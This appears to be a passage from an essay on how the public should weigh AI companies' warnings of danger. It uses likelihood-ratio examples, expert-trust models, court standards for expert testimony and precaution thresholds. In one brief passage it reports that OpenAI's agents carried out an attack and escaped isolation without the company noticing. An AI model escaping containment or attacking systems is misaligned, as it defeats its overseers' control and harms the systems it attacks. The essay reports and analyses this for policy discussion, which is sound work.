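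Poor elicitation weakens only the negative result in this example. Both tests are eight times as likely to give a positive result when the danger is real as when it isn't, so a positive result from either is equally strong evidence. A negative result from the weak test leaves much more doubt, which makes the developer's opinion more important. A company could exploit this by testing its model badly and then asking the public to trust its judgement.

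The table's figures depend on the test and the developer making their mistakes independently. If the staff's fear and the outside test both came from trying the model on the same poorly defended network, the figures for a positive result would be too high. Nobody has measured these ratios for a real developer. To judge whether Anthropic's warnings deserve a ratio nearer 1.5 or 9, critics would have to look at how often its past fears proved justified, which they can't learn from Coxon's shares or Amodei's old podcasts.

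### Trustworthiness and expertise

Listeners are usually unsure of both a speaker's honesty and judgement. The psychologists Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues built a probability model of this situation in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (2016). The model treats expertise and trustworthiness as separate unknowns that together determine how strongly an expert's report supports a claim. In two experiments, people's ratings of how convincing such reports were broadly matched the model.

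An example with invented numbers shows how sincerity evidence and technical evidence interact. A listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is trustworthy and, independently, a 50% chance that it is competent. If it is both, it warns about 90% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones. If it is trustworthy but incompetent, it warns half the time, whether or not the danger is real. If it is untrustworthy, it warns 70% of the time either way.

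For a listener who starts at 20%, this developer's warning raises the probability of danger to 26%. Adding proof of trustworthiness alone would raise it to 37%, proof of competence alone to 33%, and proof of both to 69%. Proof of trustworthiness therefore adds 11 percentage points if she is unsure of the developer's competence, and 36 if she has already established it.

The warning should also lower her opinion of the developer. Untrustworthy developers warn more often in this example, so the chance that this one is trustworthy falls from 50% to 35%. For a listener who was already 80% sure of the danger, it falls only to 47%. Both listeners have reasoned correctly from the same warning. Some of the suspicion towards Anthropic in September may have arisen this way, among people who already found the danger implausible.

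Judging a source by whether one already agrees with it is risky, though, because someone who starts with a wrong belief will come to distrust those who could correct it. In *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018), Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow compared this method with judging sources by the accuracy of their past reports. A developer's past reports are the better guide when there are enough to check. There are now thousands of such reports about software flaws but none about superintelligence.

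### When outsiders need a developer's honesty

Sincerity deserves the most weight in judging danger claims when the developer has evidence that others can't see. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with arms control. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. An AI company's progress towards recursive self-improvement is similarly hard to observe, since a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes.

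OpenAI made two announcements in September 2026 that outsiders can check to different degrees. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", and two days later that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Mathematicians can check a published proof line by line, so they don't need to trust OpenAI to find out whether it is correct. But they can't tell from the proof how many attempts failed or how much the staff helped. To assess the research intern, outsiders depend much more on OpenAI's account of what the system does inside the company.

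Insiders' private evidence may explain less of their general fear of AI than people assume. If insiders had seen something decisive in unreleased models, we would expect them to be more alarmed than outsiders, but Alexander says they are no more likely to raise the alarm than experts who never worked at an AI company. Insiders might be more alarmed and keep quiet to protect their jobs, but Alexander's observation is still some reason to doubt that they have seen decisive evidence.

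A developer that asks people to rely on its private evidence should therefore also give them evidence of its competence. It could show how its earlier private claims fared once outsiders could check them. It could also let qualified outsiders see the evidence, as Amodei proposed when he called for evaluators inside each leading company with access like an employee's. The LessWrong post *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* warns against leniency about this access, because companies try to control the scope of outside evaluations. An evaluator who sees only what the company selects is in much the same position as the public. She should at least publish a list of what she asked to see and didn't get.

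If outsiders can't repeat the tests behind a developer's published results, they need to know whether the developer reported the data truthfully. Showing that it really fears the danger doesn't settle this, because a company could invent a test result to support a claim it sincerely believes.

Evidence that a developer reports its test results truthfully can be worth more than evidence that its fear is sincere. Suppose the developer reports a positive result from the thorough test, but there is a 20% chance that it would have done so whatever the test showed. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 3, and the probability of danger from 67% to 43%. Proof that the developer reports its data truthfully would restore those 24 percentage points, about three times what the easily alarmed developer's sincere warning added to the same test. A negative report from the same developer would not raise this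 concern, because a developer determined to report a danger would have reported a positive result.

Old essays and resignations made at personal sacrifice are weak evidence that a company's figures are accurate. Complete logs, a count of the tests it ran and replication by someone else are much better evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach. It calls for companies to publish more about their safety practices and pre-release testing, for legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and for independent checks on safety claims. Whistleblower protection is especially relevant to invented or selectively reported data, since the people who ran the tests are the most likely to notice it.

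A developer's beliefs influence its actions, so they also matter when predicting what it will do. A government deciding whether to rely on a company's voluntary safeguards has good reason to ask whether the company's executives take the danger seriously.

Even here, sincerity predicts less than one might hope. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) asks why anyone would build something that Amodei gives a 25% chance of going very badly. Smith can think of two reasons: the builders believe someone else will build it anyway, and they hope it will make them immortal. An executive who sincerely feared AI but also held either view might go just as fast as one who had no fear.

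Past conduct is a useful supplement to evidence of belief. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of the companies backing Amodei's call for a slower pace had named a model it would delay. Soon afterwards, OpenAI said it was withholding its latest model because of safety concerns, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to serve its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice.

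A company also has to be able to do what it promises. Singal reports that OpenAI didn't notice its agents' July attack until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI may have been sincere about keeping its agents isolated, but sincerity doesn't help a company contain its agents if it can't detect when they escape.

### Rules for discounting what companies say

Cal Newport proposes that we "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone has independently verified them. This is a good rule for deciding what to regard as established, but it is less useful for deciding what to do in the meantime, when a hospital still has to choose whether to update its software. Even a completely discounted claim remains as probable as it was before the company made it.

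Newport's own verification also shows how easily people can count evidence twice. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he cited the chief executive of Hugging Face, who said small models had recovered much of Mythos's analysis, and then listed Fort's experiment at AISLE as a further finding. A reader pointed out in the comments that the chief executive had been describing the same experiment. The small models had also received a lot of help. Newport suggested Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, but later tests of its exploits have not supported this. His rule would have worked better if he had applied it as strictly to the evidence against Anthropic's claims as to the claims themselves.

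Ignoring the companies entirely would be a stricter rule, but it would discard useful evidence. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this rule by recommending that readers treat model releases and their documentation as advertising meant to attract customers and investors. Many announcements fit that description, but advertisements can contain facts that others can check. Anthropic's Mythos paper led maintainers to real flaws and included attacks that had failed. In the example of the developer with a 20% chance of inventing its positive result, a reader who ignored the report would keep her estimate at 20% when it should rise to 43%.

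Anyone who uses the stricter rule to dismiss AI companies' warnings should also dismiss their claims that their models are safe, though people who use the rule this way rarely mention that. A reader who disregards both kinds of statement has no more reason to feel reassured than frightened, and has to find other evidence.

If Anyone Builds It says we can learn a little about the executives from their motives, but not much about the danger. This is the best of the three rules for claims that people can assess without the companies' help, such as the argument that a superintelligence would be hard to control. It works less well for a claim about an unreleased model, where outsiders may have to rely mostly on trust in the company. An executive's motive to invent data affects how probable the danger is given the company's report, though not whether the danger exists.

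Another commentator, Alberto, says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that it doesn't matter whether Coxon's resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign, because the recent hacks have made the safety problems real. He is right about that, but he also says it doesn't matter whether the hacks resulted from uncontrollable technology or from negligence. The cause may not matter for deciding whether to worry, but someone trying to prevent the next attack would need to know it.

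### Readers who cannot judge the technology

Most people can't read an exploit or evaluate a theory of superintelligence, but they have a lifetime of practice at judging other people. They might reasonably object that sincerity is the only evidence they are equipped to use. Singal says AI is exceptionally difficult for the average person to follow right now. Even Yudkowsky, in 2007, exempted global warming from his advice. He wrote that because so many observations bear on it, people who check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to choose the right authority.

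This argument supports relying on experts but gives little reason to choose them by their sincerity. A later commenter on the same post observed that popular cranks often beat experts in debate, partly because they explain things better and get more practice. Many cranks are also sincere, so a lay reader who looks only for sincerity can't screen them out.

Judges face a similar problem when experts testify about science the judges never studied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two children with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a morning sickness drug the mothers had taken, and presented eight experts with impressive credentials. The U.S. Supreme Court told trial judges to look beyond credentials and decide whether an expert's method is reliable. A judge may ask whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed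 it, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for applying it, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

A layperson can ask most of these questions about a danger claim. A hospital manager doesn't need to understand how Mythos attacks a browser to ask who else has tested it, how often its reports are wrong, and whether the test resembled her hospital's network. She may need help with the answers, but she will be asking about the method behind the warning.

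The Supreme Court went further in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs in the equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses. The Court held that the trial judge could reject the testimony because there was too great a gap between such data and a conclusion about an adult man with much lower exposure. A court need not accept an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's "ipse dixit" (Latin for "he himself said it").

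Nobody had to question the experts' honesty to see the gap between injected mice and an electrician. AISI's results on Mythos leave a similar gap between a network without defenders and a guarded hospital. A sincere engineer at Anthropic might be certain that Mythos could take over the hospital anyway, but she would still need to explain why the results carry over.

Courts pay some attention to motive. When *Daubert* returned to the federal appeals court in 1995, Judge Alex Kozinski asked whether the experts had developed their opinions through independent research or for the lawsuit. Experts who had developed them for the lawsuit could still testify, but the plaintiffs had to offer other objective proof that the method was sound. A lay reader could likewise demand more independent evidence from an AI company with more to gain.

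These rules have limits as a model for the public. American judges use them to keep unreliable testimony from juries, so a judge has to admit or exclude an opinion, whereas a reader can give it a small weight. A claimant in an ordinary civil case also has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, but people often have good reason to protect themselves against things that probably won't happen.

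### Acting on an unlikely danger

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The danger therefore has to be at least this probable:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of the precaution}}{\text{loss it would prevent if the danger is real}}$$

Suppose a hospital can speed up its software updates for $50,000, and that doing so would save it $2.5 million on average if the danger is real. Faster updates are then worth paying for if the probability that the danger is real is above 2%. Every probability in the earlier table is higher than that, including the 5% that remains after a thorough test finds nothing. The hospital should therefore pay in every case, and it doesn't need to work out whether Anthropic's warning was sincere.

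If the hospital were instead considering disconnecting its outside links for a month, which would cost $1.25 million and give the same protection, the threshold would be 50%. A positive test or a warning from the discriminating developer would justify the expense, but a warning from the easily alarmed developer would not, even with perfect proof of sincerity. Evidence about a developer helps the hospital only if it could move the probability across the threshold.

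Extinction would be so large a loss that even a small probability of it might justify drastic precautions. Smith compares AI companies to a salesman whose microwave has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race, and thinks building such a thing would look stupid even at 5%. His argument doesn't depend on the salesman's sincerity. A customer with independent reasons to put the chance at 5% should refuse the microwave even if the salesman had made up the danger to seem interesting.

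But the same reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice to prevent any catastrophe someone can describe. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* points out that nobody would act on an 80% forecast of an alien landing without asking for the evidence. It doesn't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, but argues that their numbers mislead anyway because people assume a tested method produced them. It adds that a government has to be able to justify costly policies to the public, and shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

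Precautions can also create dangers. According to Axios, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that America can't pause AI development because China won't. If he is right about China, the threshold for a pause by one country would be high. There might be no such threshold if the pause put a less careful developer in the lead and so made catastrophe more likely.

The unreliability of the estimates is therefore a stronger objection to burdensome measures than to modest ones. Someone who proposes a pause because the risk is 10% may need to show that it isn't 0.1%. A requirement to report serious incidents could be justified at either figure. Bommasani and colleagues similarly say that California needs ways to govern AI even though experts disagree about how likely severe harm is. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, such as a system for reporting harmful events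 after a model's release. Those reports would help people estimate some of the risks directly and rely less on what the developers believe.
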